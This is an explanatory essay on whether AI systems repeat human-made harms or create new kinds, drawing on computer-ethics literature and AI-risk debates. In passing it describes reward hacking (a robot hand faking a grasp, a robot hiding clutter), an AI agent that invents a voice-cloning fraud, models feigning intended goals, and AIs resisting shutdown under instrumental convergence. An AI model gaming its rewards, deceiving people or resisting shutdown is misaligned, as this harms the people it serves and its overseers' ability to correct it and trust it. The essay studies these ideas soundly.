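# Whether AI systems inherit human-made harms or create new kinds of harm

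## What the question asks and why it is disputed

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can discriminate, mislead, invade privacy and help people commit fraud. People did all of these things long before computers existed, and some argue that AI will mainly repeat these harms because people build the systems and supply the material they learn from. Others argue that training, high speed and running many copies at once produce harms with no human precedent, or that human values do not reliably pass into machines. If AI only repeats old harms, existing laws on discrimination, fraud and negligence cover most of them, and the remaining problem is enforcement. Those laws may have gaps that nobody has looked for if AI also creates new harms.

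Part of the dispute follows a split between AI ethics and AI safety researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers on AI ethics with those of 1,780 papers on AI safety. The ethics papers dealt largely with injustice and tangible harms, while the safety papers focused on anticipating risks from growing capabilities. Concerns about transparency and weak governance appeared in both. The ethics papers all came from two conferences, so the comparison may slightly overstate the contrast between researchers. Still, people who study biased software mostly encounter harms with a long human history, while people who study possible future systems mostly encounter harms without one, and this probably influences their views.

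### A hiring model and a robot hand

Suppose a firm trains a hiring model on years of its managers' decisions, which favored men for technical jobs. The model learns to predict whom the managers would have chosen, so it ranks women lower, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to. The result is sex discrimination, a wrong that courts have dealt with for decades.

The contrasting case is real. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots without demonstrating anything to them. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip that came closer to the desired behaviour. From these choices a program learned to predict a reward, meaning a numerical score, for whatever the robot did. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the program took the probability that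 a person would prefer clip 1 to be

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

and it adjusted its predictions to fit the choices that people had made. Meanwhile the robot learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, to collect as much predicted reward as it could.

This worked well on many tasks. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. But a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. If a fake grasp and a real one look the same on screen, people have no grounds for choosing between them, so under the formula above the two clips earn about the same reward. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which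 helped the evaluators judge depth.

Nobody had shown the robot hand this trick, and the method gave people no way to demonstrate anything to it. The flaw was human in the sense that the people judging the robot misjudged the depth, but the robot did not learn the trick by copying a habit of theirs.

### The argument in four premises

The view that AI mainly repeats human harms is easier to test when its steps stand apart:

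1. AI systems get their aims and habits from people.
2. So their harmful behaviour will be of kinds that people already show.
3. Societies already know those kinds of behaviour and restrain them.
4. So AI adds no new kind of danger.

Both steps that begin with "so" can fail even if the claims before them are true. A system could get its aim directly from its makers but pursue it in a way that no person would think of or could carry out. Then (1) would be true and (2) false. The step to (4) can fail because the restraints in (3) depend partly on people fearing prison, needing sleep and accomplices, and being in only one place at a time. A system might behave exactly like a human swindler and still get past safeguards that rely on those limits.

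A weaker version of the argument keeps (2) but adds a doubt about whether the restraints in (3) will hold. On this version, AI creates no new kinds of harm but makes familiar ones larger, faster or more widespread. This version is weaker only in the logical sense, because the outcome could still be very bad. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales 2025) describes a path to catastrophe made up entirely of familiar harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of wealth and power, which interact and make one another worse.

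### How much of the argument its supporters accept

The writers who come closest to this argument tend to defend part of it and either leave the rest alone or deny it. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) respond to a public statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They argue that a "rogue human" with AI's help is far more likely to do whatever harm a rogue AI might do, and to do it much sooner. They also read the history of technology as showing that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. Their claim about which danger comes first does not depend on (1), and it does not lead them to (4). They say that recent advances "undoubtedly" bring new risks, perhaps including a higher chance that some future system goes rogue.

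In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restate arguments of this sort from the press as premises and a conclusion, without endorsing them. They call the result the Argument from Human Frailty, where frailty covers limited knowledge and foresight as well as vices such as recklessness and selfishness. On this argument, AI can threaten human existence only in combination with human frailty, so reducing the relevant frailties would reduce the threat. The conclusion is that societies, which have good reasons to reduce these frailties anyway, need not spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent machine takes over.

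Swoboda and colleagues' objection to the first of these steps also bears on (1). They imagine researchers who work separately, none of them careless, whose results combine into something dangerous. A defender can call the failure to coordinate a frailty, but answering every counterexample this way makes the claim true of all technology and therefore uninformative. The phrase "from people" in (1) has the same problem. If it covers every consequence of anything a designer did, the robot hand's trick came from people too, and (1) doesn't support (2). To support it, (1) has to mean that people had the aim or habit first and the system acquired it from them. Swoboda and colleagues also suggest that people may be unable to overcome even their familiar frailties well enough to manage the risk, which bears on (3).

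Bryson and Kime come closest to stating (4) plainly in *Just an Artifact*, which predates today's language models. They hold that the promises and threats of AI are "not qualitatively different" from those of other products of human culture, such as factories, advertising and weapons. They compare AI with artifacts, not human wrongdoers, so one could accept their conclusion and still reject (1) entirely.

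Grace (2022) makes the fullest case for (1) and (3), though she remains worried. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists the gaps she sees in the usual argument that superhuman AI would destroy humanity. One gap is how far an AI's values would be from human ones. People's values differ, so "human values" covers a range, and a system trained towards human goals might fall within it. She argues that a larger set of agents outside that range have worse values but are kept in line by incentives, as most bad people are. She compares learning values to learning faces, where image generators trained on many photographs almost never leave out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might.

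The comparison is hopeful, but Grace says it fails if training accidentally produces a system that only pretends to have the intended goals, because its real goals could then be almost anything. To support (3), she compares AI systems to corporations. Replacing "AI system" with "corporation" in the standard argument for doom seems to prove that corporations will end the world, yet societies have so far kept them more or less under control. She also gives the obvious reply that corporations consist of people, which makes them easier to control. Much of the disagreement over (3) is about how much societies' control over corporations depends on this difference. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

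One can also hold something like (3) without (1). In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, Barnett grants that there will be "unaligned" AIs, whose goals differ from those of people. He doubts that any single one will be strong enough to overthrow existing governments by surprise, so he expects them to integrate into society and pursue their goals there.

Other writers accept that AI systems resemble people but do not find this reassuring. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) grants that language models do not fit the classic picture of a machine with arbitrary, hard-to-understand goals, but argues that they pose risks of their own. The essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* offers the British colonisation of Australia as one historical parallel to superintelligence. There, a society with stronger technology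 and organisation took the land and treated Aboriginal values and institutions as negligible. This behaviour was thoroughly human, which is consistent with (2). But nothing restrained it, even though behaviour of this kind was well known, so the case counts against (3).

Before language models, some of the people most worried about AI rejected (1) because they thought machines would lack human motives. *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called the idea of a robot rebellion "silly". In his view, people resent low status and overthrow chiefs because they evolved in tribes, and machines have no such history. Modern language models also lack that history, but they learn from an enormous amount of text written by people who have it. Whether they acquire any of these motives from the text depends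 partly on how companies build them.

### How companies build a language model, and where people's values could enter

A language model is a program that produces text. Its makers start with pre-training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next small piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. A model trained this way can continue a sermon, a recipe, or a scam email.

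In post-training, the company turns this text predictor into an assistant. People write sample answers for the model to imitate, and raters compare pairs of answers, much as the evaluators compared clips in 2017. When a task's result can be checked, as with a sum or a piece of software, an automatic test can supply the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the recent approach as training on internet data followed by reinforcement learning for skills such as mathematics and coding.

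Many companies then deploy the model as an agent. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new text. This repeats until the task ends.

People's values could enter an AI system at four points. The first is the choice of design goals, when somebody decides what the system is for and what counts as success. The second is the training text, which carries its writers' habits and prejudices along with their knowledge. The hiring model likewise took in its bias from its training data, the firm's records. The third is feedback in post-training. The fourth is the conditions of use, which are the instructions, tools and permissions that a company or user gives the finished system. A fraudster who directs an honest assistant brings in his own aims at this point. Swoboda and colleagues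 also identify design and use as places where human frailty can enter, and they add regulation, which acts on a system from outside.

Feedback is the hardest of the four to classify, because people supply judgements of behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. With automatic tests they supply even less, since they write only the test and never see most of the system's attempts. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose reward depends on how little clutter is visible. Its owner wants things put away where they belong, but the robot can score just as well by hiding them in the wrong cabinets and under tables. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high training score in a way the designers did not intend. Dharna and colleagues consider models trained by reinforcement learning exceptionally prone to it. Their evidence is a curated collection of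 26 anecdotes, which shows that reward hacking happens in many branches of the field but not how often.

All of this concerns the goals, text and ratings that people put into AI systems. Whether these inputs lead a machine to share human values is a separate philosophical dispute.

### Inherited, amplified and new harm

Three terms distinguish the possible answers. An *inherited harm* is of a kind that people already cause, and an AI system repeats it because of what the system got from people. An *amplified harm* is also of a familiar kind, but the system makes it larger, faster or more widespread. A *new kind of harm* differs from earlier harms in at least one of four respects: the injury itself, how it is caused, where the aim behind it comes from, or whether existing safeguards work against it. Deciding how large the difference must be requires more precise criteria.

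The hiring model is a clear case of inheritance. The robot hand is harder to classify. People have long passed off undone work as done, so the behaviour is familiar, but the hand did not learn it from anyone. The behaviour is therefore not inherited, and it is new in the source of its aim, though perhaps in no other respect. Calling an AI harm "new" is not very informative without specifying in which respect it is new.

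Where a behaviour comes from is therefore a separate question from what kind of behaviour it is, though the two are easy to confuse. AlphaGo Zero, a program by DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, one of its makers, as saying that over 40 days of training the program arrived at the standard corner sequences that human players had refined over thousands of years, then began to drop some of them in favour of sequences that no human knew. For a while it played like a person without having copied one, presumably because the same moves work in Go whoever makes them. Human-looking misconduct in an AI system could likewise come from a task that rewards cheating rather than from imitation, and the behaviour alone does not show which.

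A prejudice inherited from people can also cause a harm that is arguably new. Suppose that every employer in a city buys the same hiring model, which learned its prejudice from old hiring records. An applicant whom one biased manager turned away could once try another firm, but now the other firms give the same answer. One could call this amplified discrimination, or one could call it new because it removes an escape on which people used to rely. Tracing the prejudice to the old records would not settle the matter.

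The remedies also differ. A firm can deal with prejudice at its source by correcting its hiring records or no longer using them. The robot hand had no bad examples to remove, so the evaluators needed a better view of what it was doing.

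## When a harm counts as new

In the 1980s and 1990s, philosophers who studied the ethics of computing disagreed over whether the problems computers raised were old ones in a new setting or had no real precedent. Much of the disagreement depended on what they compared a new harm with, and the same is true of the debate about AI.

### New species or no precedent

Johnson (1999), in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, calls the moral problems of computing "new species of traditional moral issues". They always involve familiar ideas, such as privacy, property or putting people at risk, but some new feature makes the existing rules hard to apply. Her main example is the ownership of software. Patents, copyright and trade secrets all existed before computers, but nobody had owned anything quite like a program. Lawmakers could see it as the expression of an idea, which copyright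 protects, as a process for changing the inside of a computer, or as a series of mental steps that a person could in principle think through and that perhaps nobody should own. Johnson holds that none of these answers was correct in advance, and that policymakers partly made software what it is by deciding how to treat it.

The philosopher James Moor had already named such gaps "policy vacuums" in 1985. They arise when a technology lets people do something and no rule covers whether they should. When organisations first stored data on mainframe computers, for example, no law or formal policy stopped anyone with access from reading other people's files, even though prying into someone's papers was already considered wrong. This complicates the premise that societies already know and restrain the harms that AI repeats.

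Maner (1999), in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, goes further than Johnson. He counts a problem as unique to computing if computers are essential to it, it exploits a property that only computers have, and it would not have arisen without them, at least in its present form. To show that a problem qualifies, he argues that it has no satisfactory analogy. Such an analogy would have to involve another kind of machine, and people's moral intuitions about it would have to carry over readily to the computer case.

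One of Maner's cases is a hospital computer system in Washington, D.C., that failed on September 19, 1989. The system counted the days since January 1, 1900, in a unit of memory that could not hold a number above 32,767, and that day was number 32,768. Maner rejects a comparison with a car's odometer running out of digits and returning to zero, because the car's engine and brakes keep working when that happens.

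### Half a cent from every account

Another of Maner's examples is a theft that programmers call salami slicing. A programmer at a bank writes code that moves half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts into his own. Over a year he collects

100,000 × $0.005 × 12 = $6,000

Maner finds three things unusual about this scheme: each transfer costs almost nothing, the scheme runs without further attention, and no victim loses enough to care about. He concludes that computers have made possible a new kind of theft, one that takes very little from each victim.

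But there is a close analogy. Suppose a shopkeeper tampers with a mechanical scale so that it reads slightly heavy. Every customer then overpays a little, the shopkeeper has nothing more to do, and nobody loses enough to complain. The scale is a machine but not a computer, and most people would call what the shopkeeper does theft, so the comparison seems to meet both of Maner's conditions. He could reply that the scale affects only people who come into the shop, while the program affects 100,000 people at once. But that is a difference in the number of victims, and Maner says in the same paper that he no longer thinks problems "merely aggravated" by computers deserve special status.

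Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, similarly conclude that none of Maner's cases is uncontroversially unique. They add that it would be surprising if any important moral issue belonged to one field alone. No evidence could ever refute the reply that a unique case will eventually turn up. According to a summary in a course text from WelTec, a New Zealand polytechnic, the philosopher Herman Tavani argues that even if some problems could not have existed without computers, it does not follow that the *ethical* issues they raise are unique.

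Floridi and Sanders also criticise Johnson because a new species can differ slightly or drastically from its ancestors, and her metaphor leaves open which applies to computing.

The question is difficult partly because "unique" can mean several things. *Foundational issues in information ethics* sets out a very strong meaning, under which existing moral principles do not fully cover some computer problems, so even a perfectly intelligent observer could not settle them from those principles alone. Few disputes about AI need such a strong meaning. For example, a fraud can defeat the police and the courts even though every moral theory condemns it.

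### Three origins of bias

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum asked how bias gets into computer systems. They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and divided such bias into three categories.

*Preexisting bias* comes from attitudes, practices or institutions that existed before the system, and it can enter unintentionally. For example, software designers sometimes unknowingly made programs that suited male users better than female users.

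*Technical bias* comes from the way designers solve technical problems. Some American polling places introduced computer-counted punch-card ballots, which required voters to follow long written directions. Voters with little education were more likely to spoil their ballots by skipping an office or choosing more than one candidate for it.

*Emergent bias* appears only when people use the system, often because the users or their circumstances differ from what the designers expected. For example, much American educational software taught through games that rewarded competitive, individual play. These games disadvantaged pupils from cultures that discourage competition and value cooperation.

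Only preexisting bias is inherited. The voting system's designers need not have had anything against voters with little schooling, because the difficulty came from the cards and the directions. The educational software is a less clear case, since its designers did pass on their culture's taste for competition. But that taste is not a prejudice against cooperative children, and the unfairness arose only when those children had to use the program.

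The voting case also shows that an old kind of injury can have a new origin. Officials once used literacy tests to keep poorly educated Americans from voting. Some poorly educated voters also lost their votes because of the punch cards, though no one intended this.

### Four tests of novelty

These disputes suggest turning the four respects in which a harm can be new into separate tests, each of which compares the harm with its closest precedent:

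- **Injury:** whether the victim loses something that earlier wrongs did not take.
- **Causal route:** whether the harm comes about through steps that were not available before.
- **Source of the aim:** whether a person had the harmful aim first, or the system arrived at it without one.
- **Safeguards:** whether the laws, habits and checks that contained the earlier harm still contain this one.

Suppose a fraudster finds a recording of a young woman online, uses AI software to copy her voice, and phones her father to beg for bail money. The father loses money and has a bad fright, the same injury suffered by earlier victims of strangers posing as relatives in trouble. The aim is old too, because it is entirely the fraudster's.

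The causal route is harder to judge. Impersonation is ancient, but a stranger normally needed talent and practice to sound like one particular man's daughter. Whether this makes the route new depends on how one describes it. "Pretending to be someone else" has countless precedents, but "synthesising a chosen person's voice from a recording" has none before the relevant software existed. People can therefore get the answer they want by choosing a more general or more detailed description. The argument between Maner and his critics has the same weakness.

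The harm is partly new, judging by which safeguards still work. The father's first protection was his ability to recognize his daughter's voice, and that fails. Calling her back works as well as ever, and so does a bank's delay on large transfers. Existing fraud law already covers the call, although the police still have to find the caller.

So the cloned voice is old in two respects, arguably new in another and partly new in the last. I don't think a single verdict would be more useful, because people want the answer for different purposes. A bank deciding whether to keep accepting voices as proof of identity needs to know about safeguards. The source of the aim matters more to someone asking whether AI systems get their bad behaviour from people. A further question is the software's marginal risk, which is researchers' term for how much it adds to what the fraudster could have done with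 a telephone and a good story.

The plan to deceive can also come from an AI system instead of a person, without the victim noticing any difference. Suppose a charity tells an AI agent to raise money, and the agent works out the voice trick on its own. The father hears the same call and loses the same money, but no person planned to deceive him. Fraud normally requires that someone intended to deceive, so a law that easily covered the first call might not cover the second.

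### When a difference of scale becomes a difference of kind

An amplified harm might grow so much that it becomes a new kind of harm. Johnson distinguishes between possibilities that computers create and those they only enhance. A shop could always have recorded every sale, at great trouble and expense. Computers made the recording instant and effortless, so she says they enhanced this possibility rather than created it. But she also observes that a business can combine such records into a profile of each customer, which makes buying something a very different act from handing over cash.

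Salami slicing allows a more exact answer. If the thief gains *g* from each transfer and each transfer costs him *c*, then *n* transfers bring him

*n*(*g* − *c*)

When *g* is half a cent, a clerk who makes the transfers by hand spends more than that in time alone, so the expression is negative and each extra transfer adds to his loss. Once a computer brings *c* below half a cent, each extra transfer adds to the profit. The cost of computing fell gradually, but the crime became profitable only when *c* fell below *g*.

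Speed can work in the same way. Maner describes traders who profit from brief gaps between the price of shares and the price of contracts to buy them later. Anyone could do the arithmetic on a scratch pad, but the prices would move before they finished. Computers made the calculation fast enough to act on, and many analysts believed that such trading accelerated, but did not start, a sharp fall in American share prices in September 1986.

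Growth in the scale of a harm makes it a new kind of harm when it crosses a threshold that something else depends on, often the capacity of a safeguard. A court that hears complaints one by one can handle twice as many by sitting longer, but perhaps not ten thousand times as many. If the number of scam emails rises sharply but spam filters still stop nearly all of them, the harm has grown but is still the same kind of harm.

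A harm can therefore stop being new. Automated high-speed trading probably contributed to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when prices on American markets collapsed within minutes. Regulators responded with new limits on trading, including circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. These safeguards addressed a harm that the old ones had not prevented. Regulators can fill policy vacuums in this way, although people may suffer a good deal before they do.

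### AI as normal technology

The Flash Crash example comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which argues at length for continuity. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean minor. They are most concerned about harms such as inequality, mass surveillance and the loss of social trust, which they expect because people and organisations will use AI to advance their own interests, amplifying instabilities that societies already have.

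Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safeguards is clearest in the case of phishing, where an attacker uses a deceptive email to steal someone's password. An AI model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, so training it to refuse harmful requests does little good. But companies also have email filters, browser warnings, operating system security features and staff training. These defenses developed over decades against human attackers, and they think the defenses need strengthening rather than replacing.

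They apply similar reasoning to a machine that pursues the wrong goal. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but they expect its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. They accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but see this as an engineering problem and think AI can also help detect the deception.

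Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its makers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the risk may turn out to be zero and that research could show whether it is. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war is different because no measurement made today could settle whether it will happen. "Speculative" describes the kind of uncertainty we face, but it does not show that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that it is small depends on the claim that people will adopt AI slowly and test it carefully first.

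The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that claim, arguing that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying a tool to predict sepsis, when the boldest ones set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly bypassing their institutions. It also describes how an untested update led the chatbot Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" for hours. The company took Grok down briefly, then put it back in front of millions of people. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a chatbot on a social network does not make important decisions. The study of doctors is harder for them to answer, although a doctor who consults a chatbot still makes the decision herself.

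The AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more deeply about future AI. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years of its 2025 reply, and to become so capable that current estimates of its limits would no longer matter. It agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that progress need not involve a sudden jump, but compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous yet dangerously steep to ski. Gradual progress can cross a threshold, as the falling cost of computing did for salami slicing, so gradual development does not show that AI's harms will stay familiar.

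Other critics object to the comparison with older technologies. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) argues that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that the advanced systems that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider possible would start a debate about whether machines are conscious and deserve legal rights, something electricity never did.

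In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the complaint that their view is almost tautological. They say it is worth stating because it contrasts with the view that superintelligence is coming, and that each view can look tautological to the people who hold it. This defence depends on "normal" not covering everything that might happen, and they do make predictions that could fail, including slow adoption wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

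Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about all of this, some AI harms could still be new by one of the four tests. The Flash Crash happened through a causal route that human traders could not have followed by hand, and regulators needed new rules to deal with it. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that institutions can cope with AI, which could be true even if institutions haven't seen every harm before.

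### Autonomy and the responsibility gap

In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) accept much of the case that AI harms continue older, human-made ones. They note that older technologies also carried values, and repeat the well-known example of Robert Moses's low bridges in New York, which limited public transport from poorer and mostly non-white districts to more affluent public spaces. They see biased algorithms as largely the same problem.

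Gabriel and Ghazavi think AI differs from earlier machines because of its autonomy. A hammer cannot respond to its surroundings, and a simple switch responds in only one way. A trained AI system contains a vast network of such switches and can learn new responses to its inputs, some of which surprise its designers. We can ask whether a car's designers showed compassion for its users. With an AI system, Gabriel and Ghazavi think we can also ask whether the system itself is compassionate, meaning whether it would behave compassionately across many different circumstances. They do not claim that it has a mind. If they are right, AI is most likely to differ from earlier machines on the test of where the aim comes from.

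Maner stressed that even ordinary programs baffle the people who write them, so surprise alone is not new. Testing every possible input to a routine that only accepts a name, an address and a telephone number would take about 10⁶⁶ test cases. But people wrote the instructions in those programs, whereas a learning system gets much of its behaviour from training, and some systems keep learning after their makers hand them over.

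Gabriel and Ghazavi say this raises the question of who is responsible for such behaviour. Andreas Matthias had given an answer in 2004, which he called the *responsibility gap*. We can fairly blame people for what a machine does only if they could sufficiently foresee and control it. The makers of a learning machine cannot foresee everything it will learn, and its operators may not be able to either. So if it causes harm through something it has learned, it may be unfair to blame anyone. For example, a hospital system that keeps learning from new patients might pick up a misleading pattern, even though everyone involved was careful, and send a seriously ill man home. On Matthias's view, societies must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

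The main objection is that people can be responsible for a harm without having foreseen it in detail. The hospital chose to use a system that it knew to be unpredictable, and it can be held responsible for that choice. In many places the law treats the owners of dangerous animals this way, and employers often have to pay for harm their employees cause. Maner similarly argued that because engineers cannot fully predict how ordinary software will behave, they have a special duty to test it, so unpredictability increases their responsibility.

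This seems to me a good answer to the worry that victims will go without compensation, since a legislature can decide who pays. It is less convincing about blame, because a hospital that took every reasonable precaution has not done wrong merely because a law makes it pay. Harm without blame is not new, since storms and honest accidents cause it too. But here the harm comes from a decision based on the victim's medical records, and when a person makes that sort of decision badly, we are used to having someone to blame.

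Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders have proposed a more radical way to close the gap. Gabriel and Ghazavi report that Floridi and Sanders argue an AI system can itself be a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. The machine could then be accountable for what it did. It is unclear how much protection that accountability would offer if the machine does not fear punishment.

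## Whether makers pass their values to the machines they make

### Wiener and Samuel

People were already arguing in 1960 about whether machines get their aims from the people who build them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* that year, the mathematician Norbert Wiener rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. He also rejected the conclusion many people drew from it, that a machine would always stay under its makers' control.

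His best example was a program at IBM that played checkers. In its simplest form, such a program gives each possible move the score

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where each f measures a feature of the resulting position, such as pieces gained or freedom to move, and each w is a weight for how much that feature matters. The programmer chose the features, but the program adjusted the weights itself. From time to time it stopped playing and worked out which weights best fitted its record of won and lost games. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the man who had programmed it, with tactics he had not foreseen.

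Wiener also worried about speed, because people might understand what a fast machine was doing only after it had finished. A bottle factory set to produce as much as possible could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games could win on points and destroy the country if the rules for winning left out what the country cared about.

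Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. According to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he said that a machine has no will and, unless it malfunctions, puts out only what has been put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer has specified. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

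Wiener had once held a similar view. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), Samuel looked back at a 1952 paper in which Wiener wrote that the dangers of machines were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought Wiener was calm partly because he believed computers would always be much simpler than brains. Samuel considered Wiener's later fears almost paranoid and, by 1981, largely unjustified.

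Samuel's reply works quite well against Wiener's examples. The factory owner did want bottles and the generals did want to win, so neither machine had an aim that its makers lacked. But this doesn't make the machines behave like people. No human manager would keep filling warehouses for six months while nobody bought anything. So the factory can satisfy premise (1), that AI systems get their aims from people, without satisfying premise (2), that their harmful behaviour will be of kinds people already show.

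Samuel's reply works less well for systems that learn most of what they do. He gave his program its goal and its list of features, and the program learned only the weights. A language model learns its features as well, and nobody writes its goals into it. The "rules specified by the programmer" are now mainly the training procedure. If everything that procedure produces counts as the programmer's subsidiary intention, then the robot hand's fake grasp counts too, even though its makers never wanted it.

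Wiener's points about speed and unforeseen strategies have therefore aged better. But he also assumed that people put a definite purpose into the machine, and warned them to make sure it was the one they really wanted. Today's developers could know exactly what they want and still be unsure what purpose, if any, their training has produced.

### Hanson's descendants

Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, describes AI systems as our descendants in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, and expects them to inherit much more from people than a purpose. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person shape their own and their descendants' behaviour, and he thinks most such genes in humans have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He argues that people want AI systems that can share their world, and so are building them with a tendency to value things like friendship,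 laughter, law and markets. Those systems will help to build later ones and pass this tendency on.

Hanson concludes that hostility towards future AIs is an evolutionary mistake. He compares it to forbidding anyone to leave Earth because people in space might one day outnumber those who stayed behind, even though the people in space would be our descendants too.

In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases conversations in which Hanson explains how AI systems would acquire human values. Hanson says companies will make AI systems act as if they share their customers' values, because such products sell best. He compares this to how adults raise children, pressing them to behave as if they had the right values until they do. Katja Grace objects that ChatGPT can only pretend to care about things, and only briefly, and Hanson answers that its descendants really will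 care.

Hanson adds that human values would change enormously even without AI. When foragers became farmers, they adopted values that suited farming, and rich societies have since partly returned to forager values. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that an ancient Greek or Egyptian visiting the present would approve of most of it after the initial shock. Hanson is less sure, because the visitor would find that people have abandoned his gods, and that they talk back to their elders and care more about romance than family duty. He also thinks people's values changed because circumstances changed and most people went along, not because arguments persuaded them.

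The two halves of this argument are in tension. Values that culture passes on reliably should not drift very far, so if they can drift almost anywhere, we learn little about what AIs will value by calling them our descendants. Hanson can reply that he expects AIs to inherit many but not all of our values, and that a human future would offer no better guarantee, but that reply makes his claim about inheritance rather modest.

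### Carlsmith's reply

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument in three steps:

- People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are likelier to kill people, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and likelier to have values that would leave the future almost worthless.
- In fact, AIs are no likelier to do or be any of these things.
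- So the greater fear is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

Carlsmith thinks the argument depends on AIs being no more likely to do these things, and that Hanson has not supported that claim well enough. Hanson expects AIs to resemble people because companies will design them for jobs that people now do. But an AI could fit into the human economy without having human values, just as a spy can work in a foreign ministry for years and be an excellent colleague.

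Hanson also expects laws and social incentives to restrain AIs as they restrain people. Carlsmith says Hanson takes too much for granted, because these protections might not hold if AIs had most of the hard power. Police can arrest a murderer because they and their allies are stronger than he is. Carlsmith's objection is to premise (3), that societies know how to restrain the behaviour in question, and it applies even if AIs have thoroughly human values.

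Carlsmith finds the claim about drift more interesting. If human values, left alone, would change until our descendants built a world we would consider worthless even after fully understanding it, anyone who cares about the future would have a reason to try to influence those values. That prospect would not make a worthless future built by AIs any better. Carlsmith is uneasy about exerting that much control over later generations, and he thinks Hanson is right to raise the issue.

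Hanson's side can point out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values in advance. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. Even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that nobody had prevented their existence. A better test is whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they did not fix our values. For example, if we could convince Aristotle that slavery is wrong, he would agree that preventing its abolition would have been a mistake. But Hanson cannot easily use this answer, because he denies that reasoning did much to change values.

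### Two pictures of an AI's goals

An older argument about AI assumes that machines inherit no values from their makers. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system's intelligence can vary independently of how good its goals are. AI Frontiers explains that this can be read simply as advice to work on both. The stronger version treats a powerful AI's ultimate goals as a random draw from all possible goals. On this view, few possible goals would leave people alive, so the outcome will probably be disastrous.

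On this view, goals that seem safe are also dangerous, because many different goals call for the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. This is known as instrumental convergence. In one version of Nick Bostrom's paperclip example, an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips can never be certain it has counted them correctly, so it turns the whole solar system into equipment for checking.

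The difference between the random draw and inheritance comes down to probabilities. Let P(g) be the probability that an AI ends up with goal g. Then

P(people survive) = the sum of P(g) over all goals g that would leave people alive

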